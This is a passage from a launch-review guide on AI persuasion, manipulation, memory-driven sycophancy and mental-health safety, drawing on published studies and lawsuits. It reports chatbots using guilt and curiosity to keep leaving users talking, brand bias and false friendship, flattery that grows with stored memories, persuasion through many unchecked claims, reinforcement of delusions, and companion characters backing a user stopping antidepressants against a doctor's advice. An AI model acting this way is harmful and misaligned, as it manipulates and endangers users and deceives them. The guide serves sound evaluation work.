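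An ordinary update can also make a model more persuasive. The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A company that tests persuasion only when it releases a larger model could therefore miss the bigger changes.

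The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If an updated model persuades more people, reviewers should have someone fact-check its claims before treating the result as a success.

### How AI compares with expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with motivated human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The first three experiments measured changes in political opinion after a text conversation.

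| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
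| The same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | Instructions to argue with information | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

None of the human persuaders reliably beat the unrestricted AI. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters matched its persuasiveness. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that rating fell only about half as much.

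The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they thought the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This result is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation, because a long stream of facts looks like evidence, but people can't weigh it properly if some of it is false and they have no time to check it.

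In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation about politics may therefore do limited lasting harm, but a user may send money or sign a contract before the effect fades, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day may hear the argument again.

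These experiments measured how persuasive models could be when told to persuade people who had agreed to a conversation. They do not show how often an ordinary assistant tries to persuade people. For a launch review, the most practical lesson is that the length and speed of replies, which product teams often treat as matters of style, may affect persuasion. If an update doubles the number of factual claims in a typical answer, reviewers should check whether those claims are true and consider retesting persuasion.

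### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking, including when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye used an emotionally manipulative tactic. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

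The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies said the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something interesting still to come, or described physically holding the user back. The audit does not show whether developers wrote these tactics in or the models learned them from romantic fiction and role-play. Their origin hardly matters for a launch decision, because users get the same reply either way.

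De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. After a 15-minute chat, each person said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept them for 98 seconds, and they sent 3.6 more messages. The other tactics, including the guilt-inducing "I exist solely for you", kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

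Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to write more in reply to manipulative messages in general. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. An engagement metric would count all of these replies as extra use.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Losing a minute or two does little harm, though, and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues did not test what happens when a lonely user gets such replies every night.

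They also asked 1,137 people how they would react to an app that sent these messages. On a 100-point scale, intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the message about physical restraint and 43 after the curiosity message. People still recognised the curiosity message as more manipulative than the neutral one. A company therefore has a business reason to remove the crudest tactics but may see no penalty for the most effective one. Complaints and cancellations are unlikely to reveal that tactic, so a team has to test for it directly.

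### What a fixed benchmark can catch

A static benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, written partly with AI help, to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", a design that pushes people towards something they did not intend. Two of the six, brand bias (favouring the developer's products) and user retention (encouraging a false sense of friendship), concern the company's own interests.

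Kran and colleagues tested 14 models, all now old, and used three of them, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to judge all the replies. They found user retention in 77 percent of the replies to prompts designed to provoke it, brand bias in 29 percent and sycophancy in 13 percent. Brand bias ranged from 1 percent for Mistral 7B to 64 percent for GPT-4.

A team can easily run a benchmark like this on every candidate model. If brand bias rises from 10 to 40 percent between two versions, the team can look for the cause before anyone uses the new one. A reviewer could reasonably block the launch until someone has explained the increase.

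The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so a score of 77 percent does not mean that 77 percent of ordinary conversations contain it. Kran and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt and could not test products with their private system prompts. A benchmark of single replies would miss manipulation that starts only when a user says goodbye. It also cannot measure efficacy, because the test involves no person whose mind could be changed.

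The results also depend on which model is the judge. Google's Gemini rated replies from its own model family as less brand-biased than the OpenAI and Anthropic judges did. A company should not rely only on its own model to check whether that model promotes the company. It should also keep some prompts out of training, especially since Kran and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to train the behaviour away.

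### How Google and OpenAI gate persuasion

Google's critical capability level for harmful manipulation can delay a release. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls this level "exploratory" and says it covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google bases its tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the methods from the nine experiments. King does not say how large an effect a model must have to reach the level. Google has published the materials for the experiments, so other companies can run their own versions.

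The level leaves two gaps. First, Google has lower "tracked" levels for some other risks but none for manipulation, so a model that manipulates people on a smaller scale would not reach any threshold. Second, Google relies partly on general capability benchmarks to decide whether an updated model needs a full reassessment. An update could make a model more persuasive without raising its scores on those benchmarks much, as the two versions of GPT-4o suggest. Google may run quick versions of its specialised tests in such cases, but it does not commit to doing so every time.

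OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks and barred the release of any model that still rated high for any of them after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025 it removed the category, arguing that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would rely on further research, its ban on political manipulation, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

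This approach has some merit. An influence operation may be easier to recognise from a network of fake accounts than from a test of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasive effects fade, which weakens the case for treating a single conversation as a catastrophic risk. But an investigation usually begins after people have been exposed, whereas the old category could stop a release. A chatbot that out-argues champion debaters in text also probably meets OpenAI's requirement that the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021. It is unclear whether OpenAI will restore persuasion when it rewrites the framework.

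### Who checks persuasion that serves the company?

Google's framework treats manipulation as misuse of its model by malicious outsiders, and OpenAI also looks mainly for outsiders in its investigations. Neither approach settles who should object when a company's own chatbot pushes a subscription, discourages a cancellation or favours an advertiser.

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, which Google presents as tests of misuse, are also relevant to launch reviews. The researchers put the hidden goal in the system prompt, which the company offering a chatbot usually writes. An instruction such as "encourage users to try the premium plan" gives a model a similar goal. Given only a hidden goal, the model still used manipulative tactics in almost 9 percent of its replies about policy, so a team can't assume that a harmless-looking commercial instruction will produce only honest arguments.

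Reviewers can test how a commercial instruction affects a chatbot's recommendations by asking the same few hundred questions with and without the instruction. Suppose the chatbot recommends its owner's budgeting app in 12 percent of answers without the instruction and 45 percent with it. The instruction is meant to cause some increase, so staff should check whether the extra recommendations suited the user, whether the chatbot made false claims about rival apps, and whether it disclosed the company's interest. The same comparison works when the instruction promotes an advertiser's product.

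Someone whose pay and targets do not depend on sales should make the final judgement on manipulation. At a company that measures projects by revenue, that person also needs the power to block the launch, because evidence that a feature is manipulative will often come with evidence that it makes money.

### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the chatbot have a goal that users can't see? | The full system prompt, the reward signals used in training, and any agreement with advertisers |
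| How often does it use manipulative tactics? | Rates for each tactic, with and without a persuasive goal, and human checks of the AI judge on difficult cases |
| How far does it change what people believe and do? | A randomised trial with a control group, including a decision about money |
| Does the trial match the planned launch? | Separate results for each subject and country, each compared with its own control group |
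| Has the update changed how the chatbot argues? | Reply length, speed and number of factual claims for the old and new versions |
| Are the persuasive claims true? | Independent fact-checks of a random sample, including the conversations that changed people's minds most |
| What happens when someone tries to leave or cancel? | Several hundred scripted goodbyes and cancellations, after both short and long conversations |
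| Does the chatbot favour the company or its advertisers? | Answers to the same questions with the commercial instruction on and off, scored by people or by another company's model |
| Would a good benchmark score hold up on new prompts? | Results on prompts that engineers kept out of training |
| Who can stop the launch over manipulation? | A limit written before the tests, and a named person with no sales or retention target |

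## What should a review ask about memory and personalisation?

A chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question because of what it has stored about them. This is often useful, such as when a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas. But someone who has spent weeks complaining about their sister may get a one-sided answer about a family argument. A reviewer who tests the chatbot on a new account won't see either effect.

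### How a chatbot remembers

Memory systems differ, but most work in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** Software, usually a language model, picks details out of past conversations, such as "the user is training for a marathon".
2. **Storage.** The system saves these details, often as short notes.
3. **Selection.** When the user writes again, the system takes either all the notes or those that seem related to the new message.
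4. **Insertion.** It adds the chosen notes to the prompt, where the model reads them along with the message.

The model stays the same and only its prompt changes, so a fault can come from the notes, from how the system selects them, or from the instructions for using them.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved details. ChatGPT usually added to the list only after a clear cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that the company began releasing in 2026. A background process draws on many past conversations and keeps updating its stored information about the user. After a trip, for example, it changes "you're going to Singapore" to "you went". According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

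Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and sometimes see a list of sources below a reply. OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete, so reviewers need a log of the exact text the system added to each prompt.

OpenAI says good memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. A launch review also needs tests in which the product should ignore a memory.

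### What a fresh account misses

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent 90 messages each on average. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

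| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chat history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

On a fresh account, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like the least sycophantic of the five models, but its sycophancy increased the most once it had a profile. A company that compared these models without memory could easily have picked the wrong one.

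The profiles contained less information than the full chats, but for three models they had a much larger effect. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because each profile came with an instruction to personalise. Engineers can easily check this by running the same profile with and without the instruction.

The students were a small and unusual group, and the researchers built their own simple memory system because they could not test commercial ones directly. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5 percent of the time.

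### How a correction gets lost

Extraction can also remove the part of a conversation that made it safe. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked models a related question with a known answer and measured how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

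GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7 percent of the moral questions when given the full chat history, compared with 41.2 percent when using the commercial memory system Mem0, 34.3 percent with MemOS and 18.1 percent with Zep. On science and medical questions, the rates rose only from 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. Mem0 had the largest effect on the moral questions even though it added only one or two short notes.

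Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to notes that keep what the user believed but leave out the chatbot's correction. When they made the simulated chatbot more critical of the user's mistake, the moral error rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with Zep but barely changed with Mem0. When the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. So if a user doesn't acknowledge a correction, the chatbot may later support the same misconception. Including the chatbot's side of the conversation in the notes reduced the problem.

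Keeping the whole conversation may not be enough, though. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash factual questions after conversations in which users had mentioned misleading experiences or preferences. Its accuracy was 74 percent with no memory, 62 percent with the full dialogue, and between 56 and 63 percent across seven memory systems. The full history did more damage here than in Bensal and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the earlier conversations contained fewer corrections.

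Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming figures in *PersistBench*, which tested 18 models with stored beliefs and neutral questions. The median model failed 97.8 percent of the sycophancy items. But they used a search procedure to find items that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three replies was bad, so a model that gives a bad reply 20 percent of the time would fail about half the items. The benchmark is useful for comparing models (GPT-5.2 did best, at 59 percent), but it does not show how often memory misleads ordinary users.

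### Is the effect broad?

OpenAI said in 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but not demonstrably overall. This is compatible with these experiments, which concentrate on questions where a stored belief can mislead a model. Other requests, such as translating a letter, give the model little to agree with. If users ask for a personal judgement in 5 percent of conversations, and memory makes sycophantic replies 30 percentage points more common only in those, the overall rate would rise by just 1.5 points. A company looking at its average might well miss that increase.

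OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its launch process at the time, so its lack of evidence wasn't very reassuring. The results for GPT-5.1 are more encouraging because they suggest that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

Switching memory off would not remove every risk of a close relationship with a chatbot. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot even though the researchers reset its history after every conversation.

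### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

The evidence conflicts on how much personal data makes AI more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large British study, tailoring political arguments with personal data moved opinion by less than one extra point out of 100. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to show a larger effect. In that experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received basic facts about them, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.

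The two studies may conflict largely because they make different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored AI with untailored AI, which isolates the effect of the personal data. Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure, 64.4 percent, compares tailored AI with people, so it also includes everything else that GPT-4 did better. GPT-4's advantage over people was significant with the data and not significant without it, but that doesn't prove the data made the difference. The 64.4 percent also leaves out ties, so it can't be converted into points on an opinion scale. For an ordinary political argument, Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study is the better guide, and it suggests that tailoring has a small effect.

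Neither study tested what a chatbot could do with months of private conversation. Knowing that someone panics about money after arguments with their husband is much more useful to a salesman than knowing that they are 45 and vote Conservative. Jain and colleagues found that when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from past chats, the student rated its explanations of policy as closer to their own views. This is a reason for concern, but the researchers did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

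Teams can test whether memory makes their own product more persuasive by randomly assigning people to the same persuasive chatbot with or without access to their stored history. Participants should consent, and the test should include a decision about money, because a history of debt or loneliness may matter more in financial decisions than in political ones.

### The case for remembering

Memory can help a chatbot recognise danger that no single conversation reveals. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they have stopped sleeping and on Wednesday that they have given away their dog, then asks on Friday about the maximum dose of a medicine. A chatbot that reads only Friday's message may answer it as a routine health question.

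In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) showed how much the safety of advice can depend on the user's circumstances. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another AI model score its safety from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same answers fell from 5 to 3 when the judge could read the user's profile. The researchers had not validated the judge against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

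A chatbot with memory could use details about the user before it answers. But when Kempermann and colleagues added such details to the prompt, the advice was still less safe than it had looked to a judge who knew nothing about the user. A company that defends memory on safety grounds should therefore show that memory makes its chatbot safer. The company can spread warning signs over three simulated conversations, check whether the chatbot responds better with memory than without it, and count false alarms on harmless histories.

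Safety information can be kept separate from personalisation. OpenAI says that some limited safety uses of context continue in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. Separating the two could let a chatbot recognise a crisis without bringing it up in a chat about recipes. But someone who has switched memory off may not expect any record to remain. Reviewers should ask what the record contains, who can read it and when it expires.

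### Health disclosures and bad moments

OpenAI warns on its memory help page that sensitive information users share can appear in ChatGPT's memory. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, it turns its newer memory system off by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information while using that system. The restriction reflects the terms of health-privacy contracts, but a diagnosis is just as sensitive when someone types it into the consumer version.

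Removing a disclosure can take several steps:

| What the user does in ChatGPT | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | A separate saved memory created from it |
| Deletes the saved memory | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that contained the information |
| Turns memory off | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use again if the user turns memory back on |

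A person in distress should not have to work out how to delete something they disclosed. A product team could offer one control that finds the disclosure everywhere it is stored and deletes it. Reviewers could test the control by deleting a disclosure and then asking the chatbot about the subject.

Even a disclosure that the user wants the chatbot to remember can come up at the wrong time. If someone has told a chatbot about an eating disorder, it should remember this when they ask for a diet plan, but probably not mention it when they ask for a birthday cake recipe. Pulipaka and colleagues tested for such leaks between subjects, again with deliberately difficult items, and the median model failed 53 percent of those items. The leaks were worst when memories of education and formative experiences appeared in answers about health.

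Filtering memories reduces some failures but increases others. When Pulipaka and colleagues inserted only memories that closely matched the question, average leakage failures fell from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 percent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with an instruction to use memory cautiously. A filter strict enough to keep the user's eating disorder out of a cake recipe might also keep it out of a diet plan, where it is relevant.

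### A paired test

A team can measure these effects offline by sending the same requests to the same model with three different memories:

- **Empty:** a new account with no history.
- **Neutral:** a history of similar length about harmless subjects, such as gardening and spreadsheets.
- **Vulnerable:** the history of an invented person who is, for example, isolated, recently bereaved or recovering from mania.

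The neutral memory shows whether extra text alone changes the answers. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic.

Clinicians should help write the histories of vulnerable users, so that the team doesn't have to use real people's disclosures. Engineers should then feed the full conversations through the product's actual memory system. If they paste in a finished profile instead, they will miss errors in what the system extracts from the conversations. Some histories should include a belief that the chatbot corrected, or a crisis that has since passed.

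The requests should include some that memory should not affect, such as factual questions, and some that require it, such as a meal plan for someone with an allergy. Without the second kind, a model could pass by ignoring memory. One judge can score sycophancy without knowing which memory the model had, and a second can read the user's history and decide whether the reply was safe for them.

Suppose the team sends the same 200 requests for advice with each memory and finds 40 sycophantic replies with the empty memory, 44 with the neutral one and 70 with the vulnerable one. The team can then compare the answers to each request. Say 34 answers became sycophantic and 8 became frank between the neutral and vulnerable memories, a net change of 26. If the memory made no difference, those two counts would be roughly equal, typically differing by about the square root of their total, √42, or 6.5.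 A gap of 26 is four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation treats the 200 answers as independent, but they are not if many share one history. The team should use at least ten histories of each kind and check that one unusual history does not account for the whole gap. It should also run the test on the version already in use, to learn whether the problem existed before the update.

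### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the system store, and from which sources? | A list of sources, with examples of notes from realistic conversations |
| What did the model actually read? | Logs of the text and instructions added to each test prompt |
| Do the notes keep corrections and changes of mind? | A comparison of notes with full conversations, including some in which the chatbot corrected the user |
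| Does a filled memory make the model more sycophantic? | Paired results for empty, neutral and vulnerable memories, on the old and new versions |
| Does the chatbot still use memories that matter? | Results for allergies, stated limits and other details it should not forget |
| Does it bring up private matters where they don't belong? | Requests on unrelated subjects, sent with sensitive histories |
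| Does stored history make it more persuasive? | A randomised trial of the same chatbot with and without that history |
| Does memory help it notice danger? | Warning signs spread over several conversations, with the rate of false alarms |
| Can a user remove a disclosure completely? | A deletion test covering notes, chats, files and connected apps, with the time each takes |
| What remains when the user turns memory off? | A written list of safety and legal records, who can read them and when they expire |
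| Can engineers switch memory off without withdrawing the model? | A rehearsal on the live system, including for selected groups of users |

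## What should a review ask about people in crisis and people who become dependent?

A launch review needs separate tests for users in crisis and users who become dependent, because a model that responds well to a suicidal message may still encourage a lonely user to drop their friends. A person in crisis may need the right reply within minutes, while someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may end up worse off even after hundreds of acceptable replies.

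### How many people are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the most widely used estimates, which cover people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 800 million | People per week, out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
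| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI made these estimates. It had more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column assumes the rates have stayed the same, although OpenAI warned that they could change materially. NPR (2026) still relied on the 2025 data that September. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

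To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and asked outside clinicians to review them. It then looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. Such searches are error-prone when the condition is rare. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A company that counted all the flags would report a rate of 0.16 percent, more than twice the true figure.

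Even a small product will have users in crisis. At the estimated rates, a chatbot with 200,000 weekly users would have about 140 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 300 with signs of suicidal planning. A companion app may well attract more. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, and many of the people counted were presumably in distress before they opened it.

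### What the lawsuits allege

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*). Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around its safeguards.

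Both sides' figures could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a harmful answer later, so a high number of referrals doesn't prove that a conversation was safe.

Other families have sued too. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. His mother's suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, claims that he had become strongly attached to a chatbot character on Character.AI and pulled away from his life offline. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations were not tested at trial. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Google and OpenAI face suits from families and deny the claims. Florida has also sued OpenAI, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

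Lawsuits against both companies were still under way in October 2026. Without waiting for the verdicts, a launch team can turn an allegation into a test case and see how its own model responds.

### Why long conversations are riskier

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

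*No license required* (2026), by the US consumer group Consumer Federation of America, describes something similar in companion chatbots. The chatbots at first discouraged a test user from abruptly stopping medication, but two characters eventually supported the user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and provided personalised plans. One of the characters encouraged the user to disregard their doctor.

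Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards never weakened, because the model has more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1 percent chance of being harmful, a conversation with three replies would have about a 3 percent chance of containing a harmful one. The chance would be 18 percent with 20 replies and 63 percent with 100.

Reviewers can separate the two effects by comparing the failure rate per reply early and late in a conversation. If the hundredth reply fails more often than the third, the safeguards are degrading and engineers need to find out why. If the rate stays flat, engineers need to make every reply safer or have a second system monitor the whole conversation.

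OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations. *K-Bench* (2026) found that current models can perform remarkably well when suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse emerges over as many as 20 turns. It also compared its simulated patients with real people talking to AI.

But many people talk for longer than that. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The median user's history contained 47 turns and the average was 439. A quick way to test conversations this long is to give the model an existing one and score only its next reply. The team should also simulate some long conversations from the start, since a candidate model might have steered the earlier turns differently.

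### Three evaluations compared

Three organisations published large mental health evaluations in August, September and October 2026. All three used simulated conversations, which let researchers test many models on the same crisis without exposing anyone to harm.

Transluce ran the largest of these evaluations, in which 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult, talked to 77 model variants from at least eight developers. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions or connecting the user to human support. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours.

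OpenAI's MentalHealthBench covers a wider range of conversations, including everyday worries and questions from carers and clinicians. Two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

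Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, built the third evaluation, *DistressBench* (2026). It covers only suicide and self-harm, and scores how a model responds to distress instead of checking for a stock refusal. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, relaying a report by TIME, gives the main results.

| | Transluce | MentalHealthBench | DistressBench |
|---|---|---|---|
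| Size | More than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants | 1,215 conversations, with four replies from each model | 718 conversations, tested on 25 models |
| Length | About 20 messages on average | Not reported by Diario TI | 299 with one user turn, almost all the rest with three |
| Subjects | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania | 53.5% non-acute, 18.2% high severity, 28.3% emergencies | Suicide and self-harm |
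| Grading | Automated judges, checked against human labels | GPT-5.6 Sol, using experts' criteria | A panel of judges, using clinicians' criteria |
| Main result | Newer models are much safer in obvious crises but still help with some worrying tasks | Models have improved but struggle to ask for context and judge urgency | In about 35% of conversations, models recognised distress but offered no useful resources |
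| Independence | Nonprofit, with data and special access from AI companies | OpenAI wrote the test, chose the grader and published the results | Commercial supplier, separate from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

None of the three is fully independent. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which only OpenAI and Anthropic could supply. It published a template of its agreements with the companies and disclosed the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge the arrangement.

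OpenAI had the most control over its own test. The DarkBench results suggested that a developer's own model can be a lenient judge. A company that uses MentalHealthBench can therefore have another developer's model grade the same replies and ask clinicians to check the cases where the grades differ.

### Can a recent model be assumed safe?

Transluce found that newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

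This is a large improvement, and it weakens any argument that chatbots can't be made safer. But a recent model could fall near either end of the range, so a company that licenses one still has to test it. The percentages don't predict how often real conversations go wrong, because Transluce chose many of its users to be difficult.

Transluce could reach the older models only through an API, which lets developers send messages to a model directly. The people who talked to GPT-4o in 2024 used an app with its own instructions and safeguards, so their experience may have differed.

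### Testing the app as well as the API

Most evaluators test models through an API because it is easy to automate. But an app may add a system prompt, stored memories and crisis banners, and it may switch models partway through a conversation. OpenAI, for example, reroutes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, which an API test of the original model would miss.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between testing through the API and through the consumer app, and concludes that automated API testing isn't enough to judge a chatbot's effects. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API, apart from banners offering crisis resources. Both findings can be true, because an app can behave quite differently without being safer. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its app will fix problems found in API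 tests.

A sensible compromise is to run thousands of conversations through the API and repeat a few hundred in the finished app. If the results differ, the team should find out which part of the app caused the difference. The sample should include voice conversations if the product supports them, because a safeguard that works in text may be missing in voice.

### What a good average can hide

A single mental health score can rise while the most serious cases get worse. Suppose an update raises the score on MentalHealthBench's non-acute conversations by 4 points, lowers it on emergencies by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall average would rise by 0.7 points because there are nearly twice as many non-acute conversations as emergencies.

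*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found a more extreme case in HealthBench, an older OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations. Only 332 concerned mental health, including about 89 on postpartum depression, 15 on suicidal crisis and three on psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations and still get an excellent mental health score.

Even separate scores for each condition leave out how the model failed. A missed referral calls for a different repair from a delusion that the model encouraged, and a team may want to tolerate a few of the first and none of the second. Reviewers should ask for a count of each type:

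- The model missed the danger.
- It noticed the danger but didn't point to human help.
- It offered help and also supplied harmful material.
- It reinforced a delusion or encouraged the user to withdraw from other people.
- It refused, lectured or gave an emergency response to someone who only wanted to talk.

Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and then provide the harmful text they asked for. If a judge adds points for the first and deducts points for the second, the reply may still pass. A single instance of the most dangerous failures should fail the reply, however kind the rest is.

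### Recognising distress without offering help

DistressBench shows why a test should count referrals separately from recognition of distress. In about 35 percent of its conversations, models recognised that the user was in distress but offered no useful resources, such as a crisis line. According to UA.News, Scale AI's head of safety said that models often stopped at an empathetic reply and did worse in longer conversations.

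The 35 percent figure is an average across 25 models, and a test of the reply alone misses any banner the app would display next to it. The figure therefore isn't the share of suicidal users whom apps leave without a referral. A referral in every reply would not be ideal, because someone who has already called a helpline may need the chatbot to keep listening.

Model rankings on DistressBench also depend on reply length. A longer reply can meet more of the clinicians' criteria, but a person in crisis may not read all of it. If an update makes replies longer and the model's score rises, reviewers should check whether the score still improves when they compare replies of similar length.

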